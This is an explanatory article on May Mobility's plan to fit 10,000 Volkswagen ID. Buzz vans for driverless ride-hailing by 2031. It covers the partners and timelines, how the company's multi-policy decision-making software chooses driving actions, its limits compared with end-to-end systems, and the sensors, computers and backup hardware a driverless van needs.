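# May Mobility's plan for 10,000 driverless Volkswagen ID. Buzz taxis

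## What May Mobility announced and who is involved

May Mobility is a self-driving technology company in Ann Arbor, Michigan. On 12 November 2026 it announced a plan to fit its driving system to the Volkswagen ID. Buzz, an electric van, and to put more than 10,000 of them on ride-hailing apps by 2031. May has carried passengers in self-driving shuttles and minivans since 2018, usually in small local services and usually with a trained person on board who could take over. The planned fleet would be far larger and would not need that person.

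A robotaxi is a self-driving vehicle that carries paying passengers. Many still have a trained safety operator on board, and the industry calls running without one "driver-out". May intends the vans to work at Level 4 on the driving automation scale published by the engineering body SAE International, which runs from 0 (the human does everything) to 5 (the vehicle can drive anywhere a person could). A Level 4 system does all the driving within set places and conditions, such as the streets of one district in ordinary weather, and reaches a safe stop without human help when something goes wrong. Companies often keep a safety operator in a Level 4 vehicle while they are still testing it, so Level 4 vehicles are not necessarily driver-out.

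May equips base vehicles, which are ordinary production models built by other companies, with the sensors, computer and software that do the driving. Trade reports call this equipment an "autonomous driving kit", or ADK. For several years May's main base vehicle has been the Toyota Sienna minivan, and the November announcement concerns the next one.

### The plan and its dates

Almost everything in May Mobility's press release (2026) is still planned. According to EconoTimes' *May Mobility Targets More Than 10,000 Volkswagen ID. Buzz Robotaxis by 2031* (2026), the company expects to begin road tests in the United States in early 2027 and aims to deliver the first production vehicles in 2028. The 10,000 figure is worldwide, and the article does not break it down by country, name a test city or give a yearly schedule. The company also aims to cut the cost of each vehicle by at least half, and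 said it would share more about the vehicles, testing and deployment later.

Most reports give the deadline as "by 2031", but the German-language *May Mobility lässt 10.000 ID. Buzz zu Robotaxis umbauen* (2026) gives it as the end of 2031, which could add a year. If deliveries start during 2028, May would have two to three years to reach the total under a strict reading of "by 2031", or three to four if the deadline is the end of 2031. It is also unclear whether May means 10,000 vans in service at once or 10,000 delivered in all, including any that have worn out by then.

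May and its engineering partner ECARX have chosen the Volkswagen ID. Buzz, and Monika (2026), in *ECARX, May Mobility select Volkswagen ID. Buzz for 10,000-vehicle Robotaxi plan*, reported that vehicle development is under way. When ECARX (2026) announced a framework agreement with May on 19 May 2026, it referred only to a "third-party vehicle platform" and expected to deliver "up to thousands" of vehicles. The plan has since grown to 10,000.

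The timetable may have slipped a little. In May the partners announced an initial deployment starting in 2027 and a commercial scale-up in 2028. By November they were planning road tests for 2027 and the first production deliveries for 2028. Perhaps "initial deployment" always meant test vehicles, in which case the timetable hasn't changed.

### May Mobility

Toyota Research Institute's *Toyota AI Ventures Invests in May Mobility* dates the company's founding to early 2017, and Wikiwand's *May Mobility* names Edwin Olson, Alisyn Malek and Steve Vozar as the founders. Olson is the chief executive. MIT News reports that he has three degrees from MIT, the last a 2008 doctorate for work on robot mapping. Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator, took the company in during its first summer. Its profile, *May Mobility*, says Olson worked on the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US defence agency's contest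 for self-driving vehicles, and later on vehicles for Ford and Toyota Research Institute.

The company's first vehicles were low-speed electric shuttles made by Polaris. May piloted its service in downtown Detroit within months of its founding, and in June 2018 it began a regular service there for employees of two local companies, Bedrock and Quicken Loans. A shuttle service in Columbus, Ohio, followed and gave about 16,000 rides before it ended in 2019. At this stage, May wanted to take over short fixed routes. Xconomy's *May Mobility CEO* described a company that wanted to replace diesel buses on corporate and university campuses and in retirement communities. In February 2018, the University of Michigan's *May Mobility raises $11.5M in seed funding* reported that the investment arms of BMW and Toyota had led a first funding round of $11.5 million.

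After investing in May Mobility, Toyota gave its Sienna minivan an interface that lets an outside company's driving system control the vehicle. May added its own cameras, lidar (laser ranging), radar and software. Mobility Engineering Technology's *AV Powers Bring May Flowers* reported that May would start using these minivans in its public services in 2022.

A service that began in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, that September illustrates the scale. In a slide presentation, Olson (2024) listed five Siennas, more than 70 stops and a service area of 5.1 square miles, with funding from the state transport department and a $5.5 million federal grant. WardsAuto put the town's population at 14,000, too thinly spread for fixed-route buses or even Uber and Lyft. The service filled a gap the market had left, whereas a fleet on ride-hailing apps would operate mostly where a market already exists and riders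 have other cars to choose from.

### The partners

ECARX, a Nasdaq-listed company with headquarters in London, supplies computers and software to carmakers and says more than 11 million vehicles carry its technology. The supplier listing beside Gasgoo's *Based on Volkswagen ID.Buzz, ECARX, May Mobility Advance Robotaxi Partnership* (2026) places the company in Wuhan, China, which matters because US rules restrict vehicle technology with Chinese links. In May Mobility's plan, ECARX does the engineering that joins the driving kit to the van. Under the framework agreement it is the "intended exclusive technology provider", but ECARX warned that the scope and details depended on further negotiation and definitive agreements. Neither of Gasgoo's November reports mentions the two companies signing any definitive agreements.

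Charlton Intelligence.ai has the least clear role of the participants. EconoTimes wrote that Charlton had joined to help with deployment and that May did not specify its precise role. Monika reported that ECARX will work with Charlton to coordinate the supply chain. Both accounts may be true, but buying parts cheaply and getting vans into service are separate jobs. Neither outlet explains what Charlton has done before.

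The vans would belong to fleet partners. These companies pay for the vehicles, depots and maintenance, while May supplies the driving system, according to EconoTimes, which drew on a September report by Axios. May calls this model Autonomy-as-a-Service. When May agreed in September to go public by merging with a listed shell company, Nordqvist (2026) called the model "asset-light" in *May Mobility agrees $1.4B SPAC deal, bets on asset-light robotaxi model*.

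Under this arrangement, May can build and license a driving kit, but it does not decide how many vans anyone buys. The November target of 10,000 is therefore partly a forecast of other companies' spending, and none of the November reports from EconoTimes, Gasgoo or InsideEVs names a fleet partner that has placed an order.

It is also not settled which ride-hailing platforms would take the vans. Stumpf wrote that they would "presumably" include Lyft and Uber in *The VW ID. Buzz Is Getting A New Job As A Robotaxi*, an article for the car site InsideEVs. Two days later, IT之家's *大众ID.Buzz变身自动驾驶出租车，May Mobility计划到2031年投放1万辆* (2026), a Chinese report that follows Stumpf's article closely, said instead that the platforms were expected to include both companies.

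It is still a reasonable guess. Uber (2025) announced in May 2025 that May aimed to put thousands of vehicles on its platform over the next few years, starting in Arlington, Texas. However, that agreement specified Toyota Siennas and predates the choice of the ID. Buzz by more than a year. May also has a multi-year partnership with Lyft, and ECARX's release of May 2026 listed Grab, the South-East Asian ride-hailing company, among May's partners. *CaoCao and May Mobility target Europe in robotaxi partnership* (Vimal, 2026) reported that, a month after that release, May and the Chinese ride-hailing company CaoCao agreed to examine large-scale robotaxi services outside China, beginning in Europe, which does not amount to an order for vans.

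### Volkswagen's position

Volkswagen makes the van but, on the evidence so far, is not a party to the plan. EconoTimes, Gasgoo and InsideEVs all covered the announcement, and none reported that Volkswagen had commented or had agreed to supply vans to May or its partners. Gasgoo described work by ECARX, May and Charlton only. Its reference to "Volkswagen Group of America's" ID. Buzz platform identifies whose van it is, though it could give the impression of a joint project. Volkswagen Group of America is the subsidiary that houses the carmaker's US operations, according to MOIA (2025), another Volkswagen company.

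ECARX and May Mobility would both want to announce a signed supply agreement with a carmaker as large as Volkswagen, since ECARX has shareholders to inform and May Mobility is about to seek some. Private talks may still be under way. In June 2026, ECARX (2026) publicised a connectivity award from Volkswagen Brazil, which is evidence of a working relationship in that market but has no direct bearing on vans for May Mobility.

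Toyota invested in May Mobility and adapted the Sienna so that outside driving systems could control it, but the November coverage contains no sign of comparable help from Volkswagen. The supply of vehicles is not guaranteed either, since Stumpf's outlet, InsideEVs, has reported that Volkswagen delayed the ID. Buzz's return to the US market to the 2028 model year.

May's plan is separate from Volkswagen's own self-driving van, the ID. Buzz AD, and would use different software. The ID. Buzz AD uses a driving system from the Israeli company Mobileye, METRO Magazine reported. Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA America plans to offer the van on Uber in Los Angeles from late 2026, according to Volkswagen Group. The two plans are easy to confuse, partly because Volkswagen's deal with Uber could also lead to orders for 10,000 vehicles, as Fortune (2025) reported.

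### Autonomous rides and driver-out rides

When it announced the plan, May said it had provided more than 600,000 commercial autonomous rides in the United States and Japan. Stumpf wrongly described these as about 600,000 "driverless" rides, and IT之家 repeated the error in Chinese. In an autonomous ride, the system drives, but a safety operator may be on board. Only a driver-out ride has no safety operator in the vehicle.

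May's own history rules out the claim that all 600,000 rides were driverless. Mobility Engineering Technology reported that Olson was already counting 300,000 rides by 2022. WardsAuto reported that May began running without safety operators only in 2023, in Sun City, Arizona. So if the company has kept one running total, about half of the 600,000 rides took place before then.

The true share with an operator on board is probably much higher than half. In a January 2025 release, May Mobility counted more than 400,000 "autonomy-enabled rides" across 18 deployments. In November 2026, it cited three driver-out deployments. These are presumably Sun City, Ann Arbor and Peachtree Corners, Georgia. METRO Magazine's *May Mobility Expands Autonomous Driver-Out Vehicle Operations* described the Ann Arbor deployment as a test, and Future Transport News' *Latest May Mobility News* called the one in Peachtree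 Corners May's first commercial driver-out service. The three locations match an undated release in which May Mobility referred to driverless deployments in three US states. WardsAuto listed Ann Arbor, Arlington and Grand Rapids as places where May ran with safety drivers, so even a city with driver-out tests could have operators on its passenger service.

May's wording was accurate, and rides with an operator on board are still useful because they test the system in real traffic with real passengers and give the company practice at running a service. But they are weaker evidence of how a fleet would perform with nobody in the vehicle to step in. The number of driver-out rides is more relevant to that, and May's totals do not give it separately.

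## How the driving software chooses what to do

When a van has no safety operator on board, its software alone must choose whether to change lane, pull into a gap or wait. May Mobility's software does this using multi-policy decision-making (MPDM). It simulates how each of a small set of complete driving behaviours would turn out over the next few seconds, then follows the one that scores best. It repeats this process to account for changes in traffic.

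Each of these behaviours is a "policy". Keeping to the lane at a safe distance from the car in front is one policy, and moving one lane to the left is another. A policy is a small control program that steers and brakes in response to the surrounding traffic, so the same policy can produce many different paths.

The method comes from Edwin Olson's laboratory at the University of Michigan and is older than the company. Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues (2015) introduced it for cars in *MPDM*, with some funding from Ford and the US defence agency DARPA. Galceran, Cunningham and colleagues (2017) added a way to infer what other drivers intend in *Multipolicy Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving via Changepoint-based Behavior Prediction*, and thanked May's co-founder Steve Vozar, among others, for help. Olson, Dhanvin Mehta and Gonzalo Ferrer also adapted the method to a small robot moving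 among pedestrians, and worked on a serious weakness, which is that the simulations can miss rare, dangerous outcomes. These papers are the fullest public account of how MPDM works, but they describe research vehicles, and May has had years to change the software since.

### One cycle of the method

The cycle starts with sensing. In the Michigan car, a modified Ford Fusion, laser scanners tracked the position and speed of every vehicle within 50 metres, and a stored map showed the lanes and junctions.

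The software then estimates what each nearby driver intends. It treats other drivers as if they too were following policies, and works out which policy best explains what each has just done. Galceran and colleagues kept the last 30 seconds of each car's movements and looked for "changepoints", the moments when a driver seemed to switch from one behaviour to another. The software simulates each policy from the latest changepoint, since earlier movements don't bear on what the driver is doing now. It then compares each simulated path with the real one, and gives a policy a higher probability the more closely the two match. A car that starts drifting left might be rated 70% likely to be changing lane and 30% likely to be staying put.

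A reporter for Tech Brew (2024) took a demonstration ride in Ann Arbor in a May Mobility Toyota Sienna. At one point, another vehicle had the right of way but its driver held back, and after a moment the Sienna turned left in front of it.

After estimating what the other drivers intend, the software drops any policy that makes no sense at that moment, such as moving right from the right-hand lane. It then simulates how the whole scene, including the other vehicles, would unfold under each remaining policy. In the car experiments, the simulations covered the next 10 seconds in steps of a quarter of a second. Because the other drivers' intentions are uncertain, the software simulates each policy several times with different combinations of intentions.

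In these simulations, the vehicles react to one another. If the van moves into a gap, the simulated driver behind it slows down. Planners that leave this out calculate the gap as if the other car will hold its speed. The gap then appears too small, so the van waits, sometimes for a very long time in heavy traffic.

The software then scores each simulated future. The engineers' choice of scoring determines how much delay is acceptable to avoid an abrupt swerve. Cunningham and colleagues used the remaining distance to the destination, a preference for the right-hand lane, the sharpest turn along the way and a small fixed penalty to break ties, and they set the weights by hand. The software also gives less weight to any measure that barely differs between the options, since it can't help with the choice.

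Mehta, Ferrer and Olson, in *Fast discovery of influential outcomes for risk-aware MPDM* (2017), wrote the rule for choosing as a formula:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\left[\,C\big(X(\pi, x_0)\big)\right]$$

Here π is a candidate policy and x₀ is one possible current state of the scene, including where everyone is and where they seem to be heading. X(π, x₀) is the future that the simulation produces from that state if the vehicle follows π, and C is the cost of that future. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all possible states, weighted by their probability. The chosen policy, π*, is the one with the lowest average cost. The software can't calculate this average exactly, so it draws a limited number of possible states at random, simulates each and averages the results. The 2015 version looked for the highest score instead of the lowest cost, which is equivalent.

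Finally, the vehicle follows the winning policy and the cycle repeats. The Michigan car chose a policy about once a second, which is far too slow for an emergency. The engineers therefore ran the current policy as a separate process, 30 to 50 times a second, and gave every policy its own collision avoidance. If the car ahead brakes hard, the current policy brakes at once without waiting for the next round of simulations.

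### Why a few policies are cheaper to search than every path

Researchers call the full problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which means planning a series of actions when some of what matters, such as another driver's intention, is hidden. A car in traffic cannot solve this problem exactly. If the van could choose among three steering positions and three speed settings every quarter of a second, it would make 40 choices over 10 seconds, with nine options each. That gives about 10³⁸ possible sequences, not counting what other road users might do.

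If the van and two nearby cars might each follow any of three policies, there are 27 combinations to simulate. Many of these are impossible in practice, and in a test with two other vehicles, Galceran and colleagues' software needed at most 12 simulations per choice and usually five. But the number still multiplies with each extra vehicle, so the software could check every combination for about four vehicles and had to pick a sample in denser traffic.

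This saving limits the van to what its policies allow. In the early versions, each vehicle also kept its assigned policy throughout the simulated future, unless that policy finished and another took over, as when lane keeping followed a completed lane change. This meant the software could not evaluate "slow down for three seconds, then change lane" as a single plan. In *Monte-Carlo Policy-Tree Decision Making* (2022), Haggenmiller and Olson addressed this by searching through sequences of policies. The number of possible futures then grows exponentially. Three policies with a fresh choice every two seconds give 243 sequences over 10 seconds for the van alone, so they used Monte Carlo tree search, which runs most of its simulations on the branches that look promising.

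### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A van comes up behind a slow lorry, with a car a little way back in the next lane. Slowing down behind the lorry has a penalty of 5 whatever the other driver does. Changing lane has a penalty of 1 if the other driver yields and 40 if not, because the van would then have to brake hard and abandon the move.

The software estimates an 80% chance that the driver will yield. The average penalty for changing lane is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 40 = 8.8. This is more than the penalty of 5 for slowing down, so the van slows down, even though changing lane would probably have gone well. The two penalties are equal when the chance of yielding is 35/39, or about 90%, and the van changes lane only when the chance is higher than that.

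The software can soon revise a decision to slow down. If the other driver eases off and leaves a gap, it might next estimate a 95% chance that the driver will let the van in. The average penalty for changing lane would then be 2.95, and the van would move over.

The result depends heavily on the penalties the engineers choose. If they had set the penalty for the bad outcome at 400 instead of 40, the van would change lanes only when its estimated chance of avoiding that outcome was at least about 99%. It would then spend a lot of time behind slow lorries.

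### What the car experiments measured

In the 2015 paper, Cunningham and colleagues' test car passed a slower, human-driven car 14 times on a closed track. They compared the simulated futures with what the two cars did. Over the first five seconds, the typical error in position stayed below about 2.5 metres. Part of this error arose because the simulated car changed speed differently from the real one. The predictions were good enough to complete the passes, but 2.5 metres is most of a lane's width, and a sideways error that large would matter a great deal in town.

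Merging was tested only in simulation. The car pulled in between two others because it predicted that the second would slow down to make room. With the prediction of other drivers' reactions switched off, it waited for two vehicles to pass before merging. This shows why the reactions are worth simulating, but it is no evidence about real drivers, because the simulated drivers followed exactly the same rules that the software used to predict them.

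Galceran and colleagues tested how well the software guessed drivers' intentions, using 67 vehicle movements extracted from about three and a half hours of tracking real traffic. There were 18 cases of lane keeping, 20 lane changes and 29 movements at a four-way stop. The software identified the right policy more than 85% of the time once a vehicle had completed half of its movement, but it did poorly with less than 30% of the movement to go on. This limits its usefulness, because a driver's intention is most useful to know before the movement is half over.

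They also ran the whole system on a three-lane road with two other vehicles. One stayed in the right-hand lane while the other moved left twice. In simulation and on the road, the Michigan car waited until the second vehicle was leaving the middle lane, then moved into that lane and passed both vehicles.

In the simulated version, the researchers measured how running fewer simulations to save time affected the software's choices. When it considered only the most probable intention for each driver, its choice differed from the full search's in 3% of cases. Adding a second simulation whenever two intentions were nearly tied removed every disagreement. Two schemes that only capped the number of simulations differed from the full search 6% of the time. So ignoring less likely intentions matters little in easy cases, but more when two intentions are nearly tied. The researchers wrote that judging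 the quality of the choices would take larger tests in real traffic.

Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues later described the first pedestrian experiments, from 2016, in an overview chapter also titled *MPDM*. A wheeled robot drove along a university hallway while eight volunteers walked up and down. The robot could head for its goal, follow somebody or stop. Choosing among the three disturbed pedestrians roughly half as much as always heading for the goal, but the robot made roughly 30% less progress. A taxi company would face the same trade-off between courtesy and speed.

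### Searching for the rare bad outcome

An average over random samples can miss rare collisions. "Collisions are profoundly serious, but near misses are mundane," Mehta and colleagues wrote in 2017. Most samples of a busy scene end harmlessly, partly because the simulated people try to avoid each other. If one possible state in a hundred leads to a collision and the software draws 50 samples, there is about a 60% chance that none of them includes such a state, which makes the policy look safe.

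Their answer was to go looking for trouble. The software starts from a random state and picks a nearby person who might end up in the robot's path. It shifts that person's position and speed a little towards a collision and simulates again. If the new state scores higher on probability multiplied by cost, the software keeps the change and continues from there. It then judges each policy by the worst result it has found:

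$$\pi^{*} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \max_{x_0}\left[\,P(x_0)\; C\big(X(\pi, x_0)\big)\right]$$

P(x₀) is the probability of the starting state. Multiplying by it keeps the robot from freezing over disasters that are barely possible.

In the lane-change example, this rule gives almost the same answer as the average. At an 80% chance of yielding, slowing scores 4 and changing lane scores 8, where lower is better. Changing lane is the better choice only above about 89%. The example has just two outcomes, so the software can't overlook either. The rule helps when the dangerous outcome is one of thousands, because it gives the software a reason to search for it.

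On 2,000 simulated scenes, 50 simulations guided by this search did about as well as 500 random ones. The researchers then had two people walk towards each other and into the robot's path, 20 times for each version of the software. The robot collided with a person in three of the 20 runs with random sampling and in none with the search. This is limited evidence for how a van would perform at 30 miles an hour, because there were only 20 runs per version and the robot moved at walking pace.

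The first version of the search was no better than random sampling when more than six people were nearby. Mehta, Ferrer and Olson fixed this in *Backprop-MPDM* (2018) by writing the simulation as a neural network. This let them use backpropagation, the standard way of training such networks, to calculate how a small change in anyone's position or speed would alter the cost. The new search could adjust everyone at once, and it still found the bad outcomes with eight people nearby. The robot could compare 10 policies in the 0.3 seconds available, while the older search was reliable with only two.

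### What May says its current system does

May Mobility introduced its fifth-generation system on 20 May 2026. The company says it combines deep learning, a reasoning engine and a "world model", which is software that predicts how a scene will develop. It says its world model distils physics, traffic rules and local driving culture, and produces hundreds of simulated futures every 200 milliseconds, each reaching up to 10 seconds ahead. The reasoning engine compares several driving strategies across these futures and rejects any action that fails its safety limits. This method is recognisably MPDM, and the main change is that some of the strategies now come from deep learning, whereas the Michigan researchers built theirs by hand.

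| | Michigan research car (Galceran and colleagues) | Fifth-generation system (May Mobility) |
|---|---|---|
| How often it simulates the options | About once a second | Every 200 milliseconds |
| How far ahead it simulates | 10 seconds | Up to 10 seconds |
| Simulations each time | Usually 5, at most 12, with two other vehicles | Hundreds |
| Driving policies | 3 in the highway test, all hand-built | "Deep learned and proven" strategies, number not given |
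| Published results | 67 tracked movements and a two-vehicle passing test | No test figures in the announcement |

The 10-second figure is believable, but it isn't new. The Michigan car already simulated 10 seconds ahead in 2015. The figure measures how far ahead the simulation runs, not how accurate it is. Cunningham and colleagues published prediction errors only for the first five seconds, and May gives none. A van at 30 miles an hour covers about 134 metres in 10 seconds, well beyond the 50 metres within which the Michigan car tracked other vehicles, so much of what the van will meet by the end of a simulation may not yet be in view. ECARX repeats the figure in its own announcement, but it is May's engineering partner, so this adds no independent support.

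The claim of hundreds of simulations fits with an earlier University of Michigan profile of the company, in which Olson said the on-vehicle simulator ran at about 30,000 times real time. At that speed, 200 milliseconds of computing would cover 6,000 seconds of driving, or 600 futures of 10 seconds each. The Michigan car needed 270 milliseconds for a typical 10-second simulation, about 37 times real time, so May's figure implies a speed-up of roughly 800 times. May doesn't explain the difference. Better computers and tighter code could account for a lot of it, but so could a cruder simulation, which would be less welcome.

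It is also uncertain whether the vans search for rare dangers the way Mehta and colleagues proposed. *Method and apparatus for constructing informative outcomes to guide multi-policy decision making* (2023) is a patent on that search, and its abstract closely follows the 2018 paper. A patent doesn't show that the method is running in a vehicle. May mentions "safety parameters" in its announcement but doesn't define them.

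The company also reports smoother rides and more confident driving on public roads, again without figures. Published research describes the simulated horizon, the competition between policies and the interaction between road users, but May's own account is so far the only evidence for the quality of the new world model and the learned strategies.

### Where the method can fail

MPDM's choices depend on how accurately it predicts other people's behavior. In the lane-change example, suppose the software estimates a 95% chance that the other driver will yield, when the true figure is 80%. It calculates an average cost of 2.95 and changes lane, but the real average is 8.8, so the choice is wrong even though the simulation ran correctly. More computing power doesn't help, because extra simulations would make the estimate more precise but still use the wrong probability.

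People's habits also differ from place to place. Olson said in the University of Michigan profile that conventional driving software expects pedestrians to leave gaps for cars at crosswalks, but many students in Ann Arbor don't. A van that waited for a gap there could wait a long time. May's reference to "driving culture" suggests that the company takes local habits into account, and a fleet spread over many cities would have to handle many different ones.

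Some road users fit none of the policies. Galceran and colleagues built a test for unusual behaviour and tried it on six recorded movements. It correctly distinguished two bicycles and a bus making a wide turn from three ordinary cars. At that stage, the Michigan car had no special response, such as slowing down, and only simulated the unusual vehicle in a cruder way. Six examples are too few to show how often the test would raise a false alarm or miss unusual behaviour.

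If the software has no good policy for a situation, it can only choose the least bad one, which usually means stopping. In the 2018 robot experiments, the robot often stood still when it could choose only "go" or "stop". When it was given 10 policies, including slower speeds and paths to either side, it kept moving and disturbed people about as little as before.

Tech Brew (2025) describes a ride with no safety operator on which a May van stopped for a garbage truck blocking its way in a car park. The truck hadn't yet started emptying the nearby dumpster, and a human driver might have gone round it, but the van waited for it to finish and leave. Olson thought the van's choice might not have been perfect but was safe. That is fair, and it is better to err on the side of safety. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the van lacked a policy for driving round the truck or had one and scored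 it badly. Either way, a fleet that does this often will hold up traffic and need a lot of help from remote staff.

Driving software does not always stop by default. AutoConnectedCar (2026) reported that another company recalled 3,791 self-driving vehicles for a software patch meant to keep them away from likely flood areas. Later failures in Georgia, where flash floods came before the official weather alerts, showed that the software still had no hard rule to stop at standing water.

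When Uber announced its partnership with May, it said that MPDM can handle real situations without relying on "predefined scenarios" and adapts easily to any new one. The first claim is reasonable, because the simulation works out the consequences on the spot and nobody has to write a rule for each arrangement of cars at a junction. May Mobility's *Autonomy at Scale* (2023) contrasts this approach with "early commitment", in which engineers fix the response before the situation arises, as with stopping for a red light. But in the published versions, engineers defined the policies in advance, so MPDM can combine familiar behaviours in unfamiliar situations but can't invent new ones. The learned strategies in the 2026 system may loosen this limit, though May hasn't said by how much.

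Even with a good set of policies, the samples can miss a rare event. May's system gets another chance to catch it every 200 milliseconds. As the danger gets closer, it usually becomes more probable and so easier to sample, but the vehicle has less room to react. In one of the 2017 robot trials, the version with random sampling stopped only at the last moment. Galceran and colleagues acknowledged that collision avoidance within each policy did not strictly guarantee safety against unexpected events further ahead.

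### How it compares with systems trained end to end

The main alternative, called "end-to-end" driving, is to train one large neural network on recorded driving so that it turns camera images directly into a path. One advantage over a hand-written list of policies is that the network can pick up behaviours nobody thought to describe, such as edging forward to see round a parked van. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) argues more generally that hand-written rules scale badly because human behaviour is too varied to program case by case.

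May objects that such networks can be brittle in situations unlike their training data. "Driving by memorization is bad," Olson said in the May 2026 announcement, adding that people don't need to see a billion miles of road to drive safely. The risk is real, but these networks do more than memorise. A network that had only memorised its training data would fail at almost every junction, since no two moments in traffic are identical. The disagreement is about how far learning carries over to unusual cases, and May's announcement includes no test of its system against an end-to-end one.

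May also says that most self-driving systems produce a single driving strategy with no alternative to check it against. That contrast is less sharp now that other companies' systems also reason about a scene or predict how it will develop. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 takes in two seconds of video from each of four cameras and produces a 6.4-second path and a written explanation of its reasoning, according to *Training Cars to Reason*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In 2026 the Chinese carmaker Xpeng presented X-Mind, a world model that predicts how a scene will develop. Xpeng trained it on hundreds of millions of frames of real driving, according to AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng unveils X-Mind predictive world model for autonomous driving*.

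Planning research has in turn taken up learning. The 2023 merging study kept an explicit planner that accounts for uncertainty but used a trained model to predict the other drivers, and tested the combination in simulation. *MARC*, a planning framework from the same year, extends multi-policy planning with a set of critical scenarios for each policy and with contingency plans that vary with what happens next. This would help with the lane change in the worked example, where the van could begin to move over while still being able to return to its lane. May's fifth-generation system is part of the same trend, since it uses simulation to choose among strategies that include learned ones.

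MPDM's clearest advantage is that engineers can later inspect which policies the software compared, what it predicted for each and why it chose one. If a van pulled out too early, they can find out whether the software misjudged the other driver or gave too little weight to the risk, and then correct that part. Faults are much harder to locate in an end-to-end network. Alpamayo-R1's written reasoning may help, but a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the network chose the path for that reason. May's advantage shrinks as more of its system relies on machine learning. The company says it can trace control of the vehicle back to its source, but if that source is a learned strategy, the trace ends at a neural network much like its competitors'.

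The last difference is cost. May argues that a system that works out consequences as it drives needs less training data and smaller models than one that must learn every response beforehand, so it can run on cheaper hardware. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because running hundreds of simulations every 200 milliseconds also takes computing power. May has not published the size of its models or the amount of data used to train them, so the saving remains unproven.

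## Turning an ID. Buzz into a driverless taxi

Volkswagen designed the ID. Buzz for human drivers. To make it driverless, May Mobility and its engineering partner ECARX must add sensors and a computer to run May's driving software, connect them to the steering and brakes, and provide a backup for every part whose failure a driver would normally deal with. May Mobility has not published details of its own vans, so the best guide to this work is Volkswagen's own self-driving version, the ID. Buzz AD. Volkswagen and its suppliers have published much of its specification.

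### The base vehicle

The ID. Buzz that Volkswagen has sold in the United States seats up to seven people in three rows and has powered sliding doors on both sides. The battery is under the floor and stores about 91 kilowatt-hours, of which the van can use about 86. A fast charger can take it from 10% to 80% in roughly half an hour. Yakin put the range at 231 to 234 miles in *Volkswagen confirms no 2026 ID. Buzz in the U.S*, and Stumpf considered that range "just so-so".

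Monika reported that ECARX and May chose the van partly for its cabin space and easy access. Both are useful on airport trips, where passengers bring suitcases, and on shared rides, where strangers get in and out at different stops. Powered sliding doors also suit a vehicle with no driver, because the van can close a door that a passenger has left open and the doors don't swing out into the path of a cyclist.

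May's current Toyota Siennas already offer most of this, since they are also three-row minivans with sliding doors. The bigger change is the power source. The Sienna is a petrol-electric hybrid that refuels in minutes, and its engine can keep the electronics running all day. The ID. Buzz is fully electric, so its self-driving equipment draws on the same battery that powers the wheels.

The kit could reduce the van's range substantially. Suppose it draws 1.5 kilowatts, an invented but plausible figure, and the van averages 15 miles an hour in city traffic. At the van's rated consumption, driving takes about 5.5 kilowatts, so the kit raises the total to about 7. A full battery then lasts about 12 hours instead of nearly 16, and the range falls from 234 miles to about 184. Slower traffic reduces the range further, because the kit draws the same power when the van is standing still. Heating and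 air conditioning also use power. The van could still work a long shift, but it would probably have to charge during a busy day.

Wheelchair access may be harder to provide in the ID. Buzz than in May's current Siennas, some of which have ramps. Conversion companies often make room for a wheelchair by lowering a minivan's floor, but the ID. Buzz's battery is under the floor and obstructs this. A ramp onto the existing floor is possible, but it would be steeper or longer and would leave less headroom. EconoTimes, Gasgoo and Stumpf covered the November announcement without mentioning a wheelchair-accessible version.

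### Sensors and the computer

According to MOIA (2025), the Volkswagen subsidiary that sells the ID. Buzz AD, the vehicle has 27 sensors: 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars. Cameras can read traffic lights and signs but work less well in darkness and low sun. Lidar measures the distance and shape of objects precisely, day or night, but is less accurate in heavy rain and fog. Radar works better in bad weather and measures speed directly, but its picture is much coarser.

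Mobileye (2024), which supplies the van's driving system, said that each of the three sensor types can cover the full 360 degrees around the van. If low sun blinds the cameras, lidar and radar therefore still cover the same direction. However, the van could not read a traffic light without the cameras, so it could stop safely but not always keep driving.

The van needs so many sensors partly because its own body blocks their view. The most visible addition to the ID. Buzz AD is a black housing on the roof, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026). A high sensor can detect things beyond parked cars but misses things close by. The standard van is about 1.9 metres tall and 2 metres wide, so a lidar 30 centimetres above the middle of its roof could not detect a one-metre-tall child standing within about three metres of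 its side. Sensors lower on the body have to cover that space, which matters especially for a taxi because it often pulls away from kerbs.

ECARX's May 2026 plan for the sensors on May Mobility's vans also included inertial measurement units, which measure acceleration and rotation. These let a vehicle briefly track its own movement when it loses satellite positioning, such as in a tunnel. ECARX did not say how many sensors of each type the vans would carry. May Mobility might want fewer than 27 because it hopes to halve the cost of each vehicle, but fewer sensors would leave less overlap when one fails.

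All these sensors feed a central computer, which combines their readings into one picture of the scene, runs the simulations and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The ID. Buzz AD has two independent high-performance computers, so if one fails, the other can in principle stop the van. A second computer helps less with a software fault, because two computers running the same program can produce the same error at the same time.

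### Steering, brakes and power

An ordinary ID. Buzz already has an electric motor that helps turn the front wheels and electronics that can apply the brakes. Features such as lane keeping and automatic emergency braking depend on them. A self-driving kit can use the same parts by sending commands over the van's internal data network, so in principle it doesn't need a separate device to turn the steering wheel.

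The carmaker controls this network. The steering and brake controllers on it ignore messages they don't recognise, and they limit how sharply a driver-assistance feature can steer, because Volkswagen expects a driver to be holding the wheel. An outside developer needs the message format, permission to send messages, higher steering limits and prompt warning when a part develops a fault. Toyota provided this kind of interface for the Sienna.

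Without Volkswagen's help, May and ECARX could try to work out the messages themselves or fit their own motors to the steering column and brake pedal. Developers have built many prototypes in these ways, but they are a poor basis for 10,000 taxis. A routine Volkswagen software update could change how the van responds, and Volkswagen could decline to honour the warranty. An agreement with Volkswagen therefore matters, but none of the November coverage reported one.

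Access to the controls is enough for testing with a safety operator. A van with no driver also needs backup systems, because in an ordinary car the driver takes over when something fails.

| What fails | What a human driver can do | What a driver-out van needs |
|---|---|---|
| Power steering | Turn the wheel with more effort | A second steering motor, or a second set of windings in the same motor, with its own controller |
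| Electronic brake control | Press the pedal harder | A second device that can stop the van |
| Low-voltage power supply | Steer and brake by muscle to the roadside | A separate supply for the steering, brakes and computer |
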